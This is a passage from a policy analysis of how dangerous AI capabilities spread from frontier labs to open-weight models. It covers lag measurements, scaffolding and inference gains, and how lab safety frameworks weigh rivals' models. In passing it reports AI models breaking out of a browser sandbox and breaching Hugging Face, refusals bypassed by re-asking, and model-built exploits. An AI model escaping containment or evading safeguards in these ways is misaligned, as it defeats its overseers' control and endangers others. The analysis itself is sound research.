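In an essay for USNI News, Pietrucha asked planners to study four countries (China, Russia, North Korea and Iran), each with its own weaknesses. Nobody can do that for everyone who might download a model, but some attackers would gain more from it than others. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* pictures each attacker on a ladder with some rungs already in place, others that AI can add, and the rest still missing. A model that explains how to grow a known pathogen might add several rungs for a novice and none for a state weapons programme.

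AI companies already do some of this work. Google DeepMind's threat modelling covers who the attackers are, what motivates them and what a model would enable them to do. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* proposes that the US government do a similar exercise to work out what its most dangerous enemies could do with frontier AI. For a diffusion plan, somebody would have to repeat the exercise for the day when the weights become public.

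An attacker's motive affects which defences are worth buying. Ransomware gangs want to be paid, so some may not bother with a hospital that can restore its records quickly. A hostile government that wants the hospital closed during a war has no such reason to leave it alone. Pietrucha's point about deterrence therefore applies to AI too, at least while people choose the targets.

### Choosing what to pay for

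Sharon Burke's joke about big weapons programmes would easily apply to AI, because people can describe almost any security product or biotechnology grant as preparation for diffusion.

Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this by building their scenarios systematically. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, they vary whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the ability is concentrated or diffuse, and whether the AI acts without a person's approval. These give eight combinations, and they look for a scenario to fit each. They then take a government capability and ask whether it is needed in the scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects.

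The ranking depends on the rule a government applies. If the government prefers capabilities that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries rank near the top, as they do under most other rules. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems led with 32 per cent. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the ranking as tentative. Even if larger studies confirm it, a government will still have to decide how much to spend on coordination, which is useful in almost every scenario, and how much on containment, which it would rarely need but which might then be essential.

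Buying only the capabilities at the top of a ranked list can also fail. In the loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government that paid for the top six might have bought nothing that worked. Davis makes a similar point about halting an invasion, where forces have to deploy, set up command, get past the air defences and attack, and the whole operation fails if any one of these steps fails.

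The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (2025) offers a simpler rule of putting most regulatory attention and resources into abilities that let attackers do what was previously impossible or impractical. Officials would then not need a very large matrix. But the rule would work badly for diffusion if they applied it only to the newest model, because by the time an ability reaches ordinary criminals it is no longer new, and officials may have moved on to the next leap.

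### Paying for dangers that have not arrived

General Mattis doubted that the public would pay for vague capabilities. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a "deep reluctance" to spend on protection against threats that may never materialise. Pointing to a specific model can help overcome this reluctance. OpenAI's tests of Astra showed an AI system breaking out of a hardened browser, which is easier to explain to a finance ministry than a general trend.

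Ralph Peters criticised the Pentagon for preparing for possible future threats while neglecting present ones. His criticism applies less to cyber defence, because a hospital that fixes security flaws in its software is also safer from today's criminals. It applies more to developing a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has made yet, because that work competes for funding with work on diseases that are already killing people.

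### Where the analogy breaks down

AI developers help create the capabilities that a diffusion plan has to address, whereas the Pentagon did not build Iraq's tanks. Developers' own releases can also shorten the lag before those capabilities spread.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than other existing models. Hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have since appeared. OpenAI may well have been right about that model, but if every developer compares its next release with what others have already released, many small increases in danger could add up to a large one. A company could even cause an ability to spread by publishing a model on the grounds that the ability was expected to spread anyway.

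Responsibility is also more scattered in AI than in defence. Davis's method assumes a Secretary of Defense who sets requirements, asks the armed services for options and chooses among them. He admits the real process is messier, but the office exists and has a budget. Mengesha and colleagues found that the UK had named no body to work out which capabilities its departments collectively need for AI crises. Mengesha's earlier *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes company policies as strong at "local gating" (controlling one organisation's own deployments) but weak at adapting to what happens elsewhere. If A saves money on filters, the savings don't automatically go to a vaccine stockpile.

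Mengesha and colleagues would begin by choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis, which requires few resources and can be done in advance. This would help coordination within a country, but it would not give anyone authority over what foreign developers publish.

An AI system might also cause harm without a human adversary. Traditional defence planning focuses on states and other groups of people, which Generous and colleagues call a blind spot. They doubt that threats of retaliation would work on a powerful system outside human control. In cybersecurity, a "threat-based" method starts from the attacker's point of view, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) acknowledges that this focus also limits the method's usefulness.

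Defences against an AI system that causes harm by itself need to be ready before other people can download it. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in 2026 was unreleased, so defenders outside the company had no diffusion lag in which to prepare.

When abilities do spread, AI planners can measure how long it takes, whereas defence planners in 2001 could not measure how long it would be until the next war. AI planners can give each new open-weight model the same test and record when one matches a closed model's earlier result. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes open-weight models catching up in only a few months. That is very little time by defence standards. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031.

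Generous and colleagues hope that government evaluations can give a usable warning in the "critical window" between the creation of powerful AI and its wide spread. The method of Mengesha and colleagues identifies which capabilities a government should hold, but by design it does not cover when to start investing in them, so it would not provide that warning. Measuring how long earlier dangerous abilities took to spread could help set the date, if the next one spreads about as fast.

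## How quickly do AI capabilities spread beyond the first model that has them?

Between October 2025 and December 2026, most measurements put the best open-weight AI models three to seven months behind the best publicly available closed models. A diffusion-based trigger needs an estimate of this lag to set its deadline, and a difference of a few months matters. In the earlier hypothetical, crews who repair 150 hospitals a month could finish 600 in four months and all 1,000 in seven. The estimates differ partly because some abilities spread faster than others and partly because researchers choose different start and end points for the lag.

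### How other developers get the ability

One route is independent replication, in which another developer works out how to build an equally able model. Companies used to help each other do this by publishing their methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mostly when staff change employers, when details leak or when two teams have the same idea.

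A good team can still improve its models quickly. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. In the announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote that both models have the same base and that every gain came from post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Z.ai therefore didn't have to train a new base model first. The simplest explanation for the company's progress, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, is that it is very good at this work and has been building GLM models since 2021.

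Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can save a rival some of that work. Company B can only do this once it has access to A's model, so if A delays its launch, it also delays its imitators. Lag measurements compare the scores of finished models, which don't show how much of the catching up was due to distillation.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its capabilities immediately. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. But a government that stole a model would have good reasons to keep it to itself, so a theft could give one attacker a capability without making it widely available.

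An open release makes a capability widely available because others can use the model without paying to train it. The developer decides when to release it. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, reported that the company was holding back the weights while it finished safety work. By mid-October, researchers were ranking GLM-5.3 among open-weight models. Part of the lag was therefore Z.ai's decision, and another company might have released the weights in August.

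### Why the frontier moves as abilities spread

Training also gets cheaper, so developers who could not afford to be first to a capability can reach it later. Pilz and colleagues cite an image-recognition test on which training a model to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips improved, with calculations per dollar doubling about every two years, and because better algorithms needed fewer calculations. For image recognition, the number needed halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

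Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends in one formula, *p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))*, where *i* is the money a developer spends on computing, *f<sub>h</sub>* converts money into calculations, and *f<sub>a</sub>* converts calculations into the model's performance, *p*. Both conversions improve over time, so the spending needed to reach a given performance falls and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same spending produces higher performance, so the richest developers can build something better than before.

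An invented example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose the cost of reaching any given performance halves every six months. A large company can spend $800 million on training a model, a smaller one $100 million and a hobbyist $100,000. When the large company first reaches some ability, the smaller one has to wait three halvings, or eighteen months, for the cost to fall to $100 million. The hobbyist has to wait about six and a half years.

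In this simple version, the wait is the halving time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two budgets. It doesn't depend on the ability's original price, so an expensive ability spreads as quickly as a cheap one if the budget ratio is the same. By the time the smaller company catches up, the large company's $800 million buys as much as $6.4 billion would have bought at the start, so the large company has probably developed abilities that nobody else has.

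Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the same pattern in the market, where the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks" and open models are always catching up. New dangers will therefore usually appear first at the few companies that spend the most, where model-based triggers can catch them. They will later reach developers who may have no safety framework.

Real budgets change over time. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. If the leaders raise their spending faster than everyone else, the ratio in the formula grows and the wait gets longer.

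More efficient training probably can't explain the short lags of 2026 by itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about an eleventh as much computing to train as GPT-5. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's general index against GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. If the computing needed for a given result halved every nine months, an elevenfold reduction would take more than two and a half years. Perhaps algorithms improve much faster for language models than they did for images, or Moonshot learned from other companies' models, or Kimi does better on tests than in use. The comparison is rough because Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training compute as speculative.

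Later developers can catch up completely when a capability has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more has barely improved them since. Some dangerous capabilities may also have a ceiling. Once a model can talk a novice through making a known pathogen, a better model might not add much, and every developer that reaches that point poses about the same risk. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading companies can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws first. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

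A model's capabilities may appear abruptly even when its performance rises smoothly. A model that scores only slightly better than its predecessor on a general measure can turn out to be able to finish an attack that the predecessor always abandoned halfway. The developer may not notice straight away, in which case some of the time before other models catch up will have passed before anyone starts tracking it.

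### When an old model gains new abilities

An open-weight model can also become more dangerous after its release without any change to its weights. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such increases "non-model gains" because they come from outside the base model. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Position* uses the term "model-level governance" for measures based on what a particular model can do, which covers most of what a frontier AI safety framework does.

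According to the paper, model-level governance deteriorates if developers fail to draw out everything a model can do, if they can't contain the dangerous abilities they find, or if missing an ability has worse consequences than before. The paper focuses on the first problem and describes three kinds of gain that make it more likely.

**Inference gain** comes from using more computing power each time the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini after researchers applied a new inference technique. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger closed model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes).

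A developer tests its model with a limited computing budget, so an attacker who tricks the model into cooperating and uses more computing may discover abilities that the tests missed. An attacker can also ignore the closed model and run an open one for longer. Goemans and colleagues write that model-level governance largely depends on closed models staying ahead of open ones, which are harder to safeguard, and extra computing can shrink that lead.

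**Systems gain** comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate instructions or a scaffold. A scaffold is software that breaks a job into steps and passes them to one or more copies of the model. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first of its kind to find a zero-day. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a spying campaign.

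Building a scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and once somebody publishes a recipe, anyone can copy it. Better base models also benefit more from complicated scaffolds. A developer that tests its model with the best tools it knows will miss those that other people invent later.

**Asset gain** comes from something the testers don't have, such as classified weapons expertise, a list of undisclosed software flaws, or data on enhanced pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in training computation. The developer can't run the relevant test without the asset. Few organisations hold such assets, so this gain mainly concerns governments and their contractors. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that its size is very hard to estimate.

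The gains often combine. An attacker might use a scaffold to look for flaws in a program and a large computing budget to try hundreds of exploits. In the opening case of companies A and B, such gains could bring the date forward from June. If B had published a slightly weaker model the previous autumn, a new scaffold in March might lift it over A's threshold without any company releasing a new model.

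Goemans and colleagues expect further trouble from models that control robots, models that keep learning after release, and "diffusion effects". They use the last term for the effects of many AI systems interacting, such as a chain of failures in financial markets, rather than for capability diffusion.

The proposed remedies begin with better model-level governance. Developers could ask what an attacker could get out of a model with a given budget and amount of time, which is an easier question than what the model could ever do. They could test models jointly with other companies, outside evaluators and national security agencies, and retest released models when a new technique appears. They could also forecast capability gains, which looks most promising for inference, where researchers have begun to find regular relationships between the amount of computing used and the results.

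The paper then proposes four more layers:

| Layer | Whom or what it covers | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System governance | Firms that build products on frontier models | The maker of a coding agent tests it for dangerous abilities | Picking out the few firms that matter |
| Entity governance | Organisations that develop or deploy AI | Safety committees, reporting channels or licences | Weak against open-weight models; can become box-ticking |
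| Agent governance | AI agents that act with little supervision | Limits on access and a unique ID for each agent | Needs better tests of how agents behave together |
| Cloud governance | Companies that rent out computing | Identity checks and alerts for unusual use | Privacy, cost, and misuse that may not stand out |

These layers are weakest against a criminal with a downloaded model, the case that most worries people planning for diffusion. Such a person is unlikely to set up internal safety oversight, and cloud governance might catch them only if they rent computing power instead of owning it. Goemans and colleagues therefore add societal resilience, meaning measures that help communities cope with and recover from harm, and that can also make attacks harder. Their example is a US requirement that federally funded researchers order synthetic DNA only from providers that screen orders.

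They answer two objections. The first is that the base model still limits what a scaffold or extra computing power can achieve, and most of the impressive demonstrations did use models at or near the frontier. They agree that the model remains important, but argue that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things even if a company keeps control of the most capable system. The second objection is that the new layers are premature or unworkable. They don't claim that all of the layers could start now, only that waiting until model-level governance has plainly failed would be risky.

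The paper argues that model-level governance "should be complemented rather than replaced". It is persuasive about the direction of change but gives little information about its speed. It calls for better ways to measure non-model gains, and without them a planner can't tell whether a new scaffold is likely to shorten the diffusion lag by two weeks or by half a year.

### General ability

The gap between released models is easier to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each score, Epoch AI compared the date when a closed model first reached it with the date when an open-weight model did. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

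The gap has varied widely around that average. DeepSeek-V2 took about fourteen months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 the gap briefly closed when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with the best closed model.

In May 2026, Epoch found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months on average. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

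This rule is generous, since an open model can pass while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in May, 8 points, implies a similar lag of about seven months, because Epoch AI has calculated that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling behind, since it may be partly due to the new procedure.

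Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, measured the lag between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He used a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the first public release of a closed model that matched its score and the release of its own weights. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

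Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

The lag therefore drops when a strong open model appears, then grows by a day each day until the next one. Raschka's figures measure the lag at release, when it is lowest, while Epoch's May average also includes the days between releases.

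Predicting the next drop is difficult. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used a similar chart to predict the day an open model would reach the frontier. Raschka's post, published on that day, gives a gap of 93 days.

### Cyber ability

A general index mixes hacking with school mathematics, so planners worried about cyberattacks need a narrower test. In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking its code apart to see how it works. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do 18 of the tasks, while eight normally required more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

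GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found lags of six to ten months.

AISI also ran longer attacks on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would require roughly 20 hours from a human expert. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

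The headline range of four to seven months combines results from both kinds of test. AISI has more confidence in the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few networks. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls on a network lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-guarded company.

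The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length network run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help little if they all failed at the same step. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

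Safeguards hardly got in the way. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past that by asking again a few times.

AISI's tests also bear on inference gain. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens per task and used all 96 tasks in its collection, each open model matched the same closed models as before. Extra computing didn't close the gap in this case. An attacker might get more from an open model by building better tools around it, but AISI made no special effort to build such tools and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

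CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The next estimate of the lag was longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch's index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Z.ai's own results had looked far better. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

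Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and developers choose which results to advertise, so the CyberGym score alone is not enough to show that the lag has vanished.

### Why the figures differ

| Measurement | What it tests | How it dates the lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average over all scores that both kinds of model have reached | 3 months |
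| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average over every day from January to May | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and network attacks | Between the release dates of models that perform alike | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | Back from the top open model to the earlier closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Back from 3 December | 93 days |

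AISI and Epoch measured the cyber lag differently, so the last column is not good evidence that it shrank until July and then grew. AISI measured the time between model releases. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's result as a comparison between "today's" best open model and closed models from six or seven months ago, so it probably includes some weeks after GLM-5.3 was released. The two teams also used different tests. The fall in AISI's own estimates, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, is better evidence of change because both used the same 70 tasks, but it rests on very few models.

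The measured lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch suspects that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. If so, indexes built from public tests understate the lag.

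Easy tests can also hide a gap between models, since two models that answer nearly every question correctly look equal. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, adjusts for difficulty by setting the best result of each period to 100. On that scale, Llama 2 scored 39.9 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. DeepSeek V3 later came within two points of GPT-4o.

Even the past gap between open and closed models is uncertain. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But by Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind, further than Llama 3.1 had been six months earlier.

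All these methods compare an open model with the earlier closed model it has matched. Planners need to estimate how long an open model will take to match a new closed one, and the latest closed models have not been matched yet. AISI makes this point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought a jump in cyber abilities in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the February frontier, but that didn't show that open developers could match the April jump as quickly. Epoch's result doesn't settle the question either, because six or seven months before October is only March or April.

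The average lag is also a poor deadline, because defenders who finish their repairs just as it runs out will be late whenever an open model arrives sooner. They would do better to plan for one of the shorter lags, particularly when the capability could do great harm.

### What the measurements leave out

Most lag estimates start from a closed model's public release, but its developer has usually had the capability for longer. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April, so measuring from the announcement would add almost four months to the lag. Astra, the OpenAI model with Critical cyber capability, also worried its developers weeks before its release. Defenders can use this extra time only if the company tells them about the model.

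The lags also reflect what models can do when professional testers use them. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. The browser's makers had published some security fixes that had not yet reached users, and the model used those fixes to identify the flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This shows that a team of specialists could produce such exploits with a model anyone can download. A novice with the same model and $1,000 might fail, though software that automates the attack would reduce the skill needed.

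A campaign of many attacks costs far more than a single attack. At $46 per run, ten thousand full-length GLM-5.2 runs would cost $460,000, which a government or a successful ransomware gang could afford but most individuals could not. The largest open models also need expensive servers. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card matched the frontier within a year, so people who rent servers may get a capability well before people who have only a PC.

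According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, an imbalance that US chip controls are meant to preserve. A Chinese developer that matched an American model's capabilities might still be unable to run nearly as many copies of its own model.

There is much less evidence on biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks. But good answers about biology don't provide a laboratory or the practical skill to use it, so the lag between models may be a poor guide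 to when an attack becomes likely.

Some dangerous biological abilities might first appear outside the frontier companies. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they make an exception for specialised programs, such as ones that predict how a virus interacts with its host. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3. A university group could afford to train a program of that size, and might do so before any frontier company had a reason to test for the same ability.

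## How do lab frameworks respond to what other developers can do?

Once other developers match a company's best model, a misuser can turn to their models even if the company keeps its safeguards in place. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen organisations with a framework and found that at least six took competitors' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Taking them into account could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

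Lab frameworks' reasoning about other developers depends on marginal risk, which is the risk one model adds to the risk that other available models and tools already pose. Marginal risk depends on the baseline, which can be a person working without AI, the tools of some earlier year, the company's own previous model or a rival's model. OpenAI's 2021 baseline in biology is fixed, as is Anthropic's baseline for novel biological and chemical weapons, which uses the best AI models of 2023. A baseline made of rivals' models changes whenever a rival releases a new one.

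Williams and colleagues find the moving baseline unusual. European transport regulators use existing systems to set a minimum standard, requiring new systems to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. It is hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel Williams and colleagues offer is biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories work under strict oversight.

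### Five labs with a 2% risk each

Suppose that five labs each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the five risks are independent. The chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one catastrophe. If one lab spends heavily on safeguards and cuts its own risk by nine-tenths, to 0.2%, the total risk falls by only about a sixth, to 7.9%. If all five labs do the same, the total falls to 1%.

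Misuse can work differently, because an attacker who meets good safeguards at one lab can try another. In the worst case, every attacker finds and uses the least guarded model. The right-hand column below shows this case, assuming that attackers together produce the same 9.6% chance as long as one weakly guarded model remains.

| Labs that have cut their risk | Total if the risks are independent | Total if attackers pick the weakest model |
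|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| One | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Four | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| All five | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the right-hand column, four careful labs provide no protection until the fifth joins them. If somebody then publishes an equally capable open-weight model, even all five provide no protection against those attackers. But in the opening case, company A's model was the only one of its kind from January to June, so attackers had no alternative and A's safeguards provided all the protection.

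Actual misuse probably falls between the two columns. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for a lab to lower its safeguards without increasing misuse. Attackers must know about the rival's riskier model, which they may not. They must be able to switch to it easily, which is harder if they have to run an open model on their own machines. They must also gain nothing from using two models together, a condition Williams and colleagues think is unlikely to hold. If one lab tightens its safeguards and half of its would-be attackers give up instead of switching, the total in the example falls to about 8.8%.

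Accidents belong in the middle column. If chatbots sometimes give harmful health advice, the harm grows with the number of people using them. Williams and colleagues make the same point about loss of control. A second model with a 1% chance of escaping could double the danger, or more than double it if the escaped models helped each other.

Whether a rival's carelessness can excuse a lab's own depends on how the labs' risks combine. If the risks are independent, a lab that lets its own risk rise from 0.2% to 2% adds 1.8 percentage points to the total risk when the other four labs are careful and 1.7 points when they are careless, so their carelessness is little excuse. If attackers always pick the weakest model, the lab's increase adds nothing when a rival is already careless. A clause about competitors therefore makes sense mainly for misuse, and only for attackers who can easily switch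 models.

### How Anthropic moved away from fixed limits

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because it would be adding only a small amount of risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

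In May 2025, Anthropic still introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The exception was in a footnote, so readers who stopped at the summary would have missed it. GovAI reports that many people took the implied promise to pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, released on 24 February 2026, starts with more modest safeguards than before, and Anthropic promises to raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Previously, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. The new version did not weaken the safeguards already in place.

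Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

In the five-lab example, if the lab with a 0.2% risk stops work and nothing else changes, the total risk falls slightly, from 7.9% to 7.8%. But if its customers and staff move to the other four labs, and this raises each lab's risk from 2% to 2.1%, the total rises to 8.1%. GovAI suggests that a pause would instead have been a credible signal and might have spurred governments or other companies to act. If it had persuaded the other four labs to cut their risk to 0.2% each, the total would have dropped below 1%. The disagreement is largely about which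 of these reactions a pause would provoke, and Anthropic has never tested this by pausing under its old policy.

Anthropic also rewrote its policy because the old one gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold. Doing so could force the company into very expensive measures or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like.

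### What the company plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's current framework contains both the company's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever its rivals do. It uses the recommendations to guide its research and lobbying, but does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds.

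| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the current classifiers, access controls, testing and security | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by governments |
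| AI with access to sensitive systems could plausibly sabotage them | Report on the models, the monitoring and the remaining risk | Argue strongly that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Log and analyse all critical AI development, test the models' alignment and pursue ambitious security projects | Argue strongly that neither the strongest states, nor insiders, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

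Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations for the industry on known weapons and sabotage. The gap between its plans and its recommendations is wider for novel weapons and automated research. For both, Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need RAND Security Level 4, which GovAI describes as protection against theft of the weights by state-level adversaries. Anthropic's old policy presented that level as something it would reach by itself.

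The recommended security for automated research also depends on other developers. A company would have to defend its weights against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, but developers inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. Each developer would therefore have fewer potential attackers to plan for as others joined.

Anthropic plans to advise policymakers on novel weapons, starting from the most worrying routes to an attack. Its threshold for these weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recently trained PhDs that could use AI to design and spread a weapon with effects at least comparable to COVID-19's. Without AI, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

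The recommendations in Anthropic's policy are the part closest to planning for diffusion, because a measure such as an early-warning network for disease works whether the attackers used Claude, a rival's model or a downloaded one. But recommendations only help if somebody pays to carry them out, and they come late if the capability threshold has already been reached. Anthropic could write them earlier, since it has already identified the routes it fears in its threat models.

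### Justifying a decision by marginal risk

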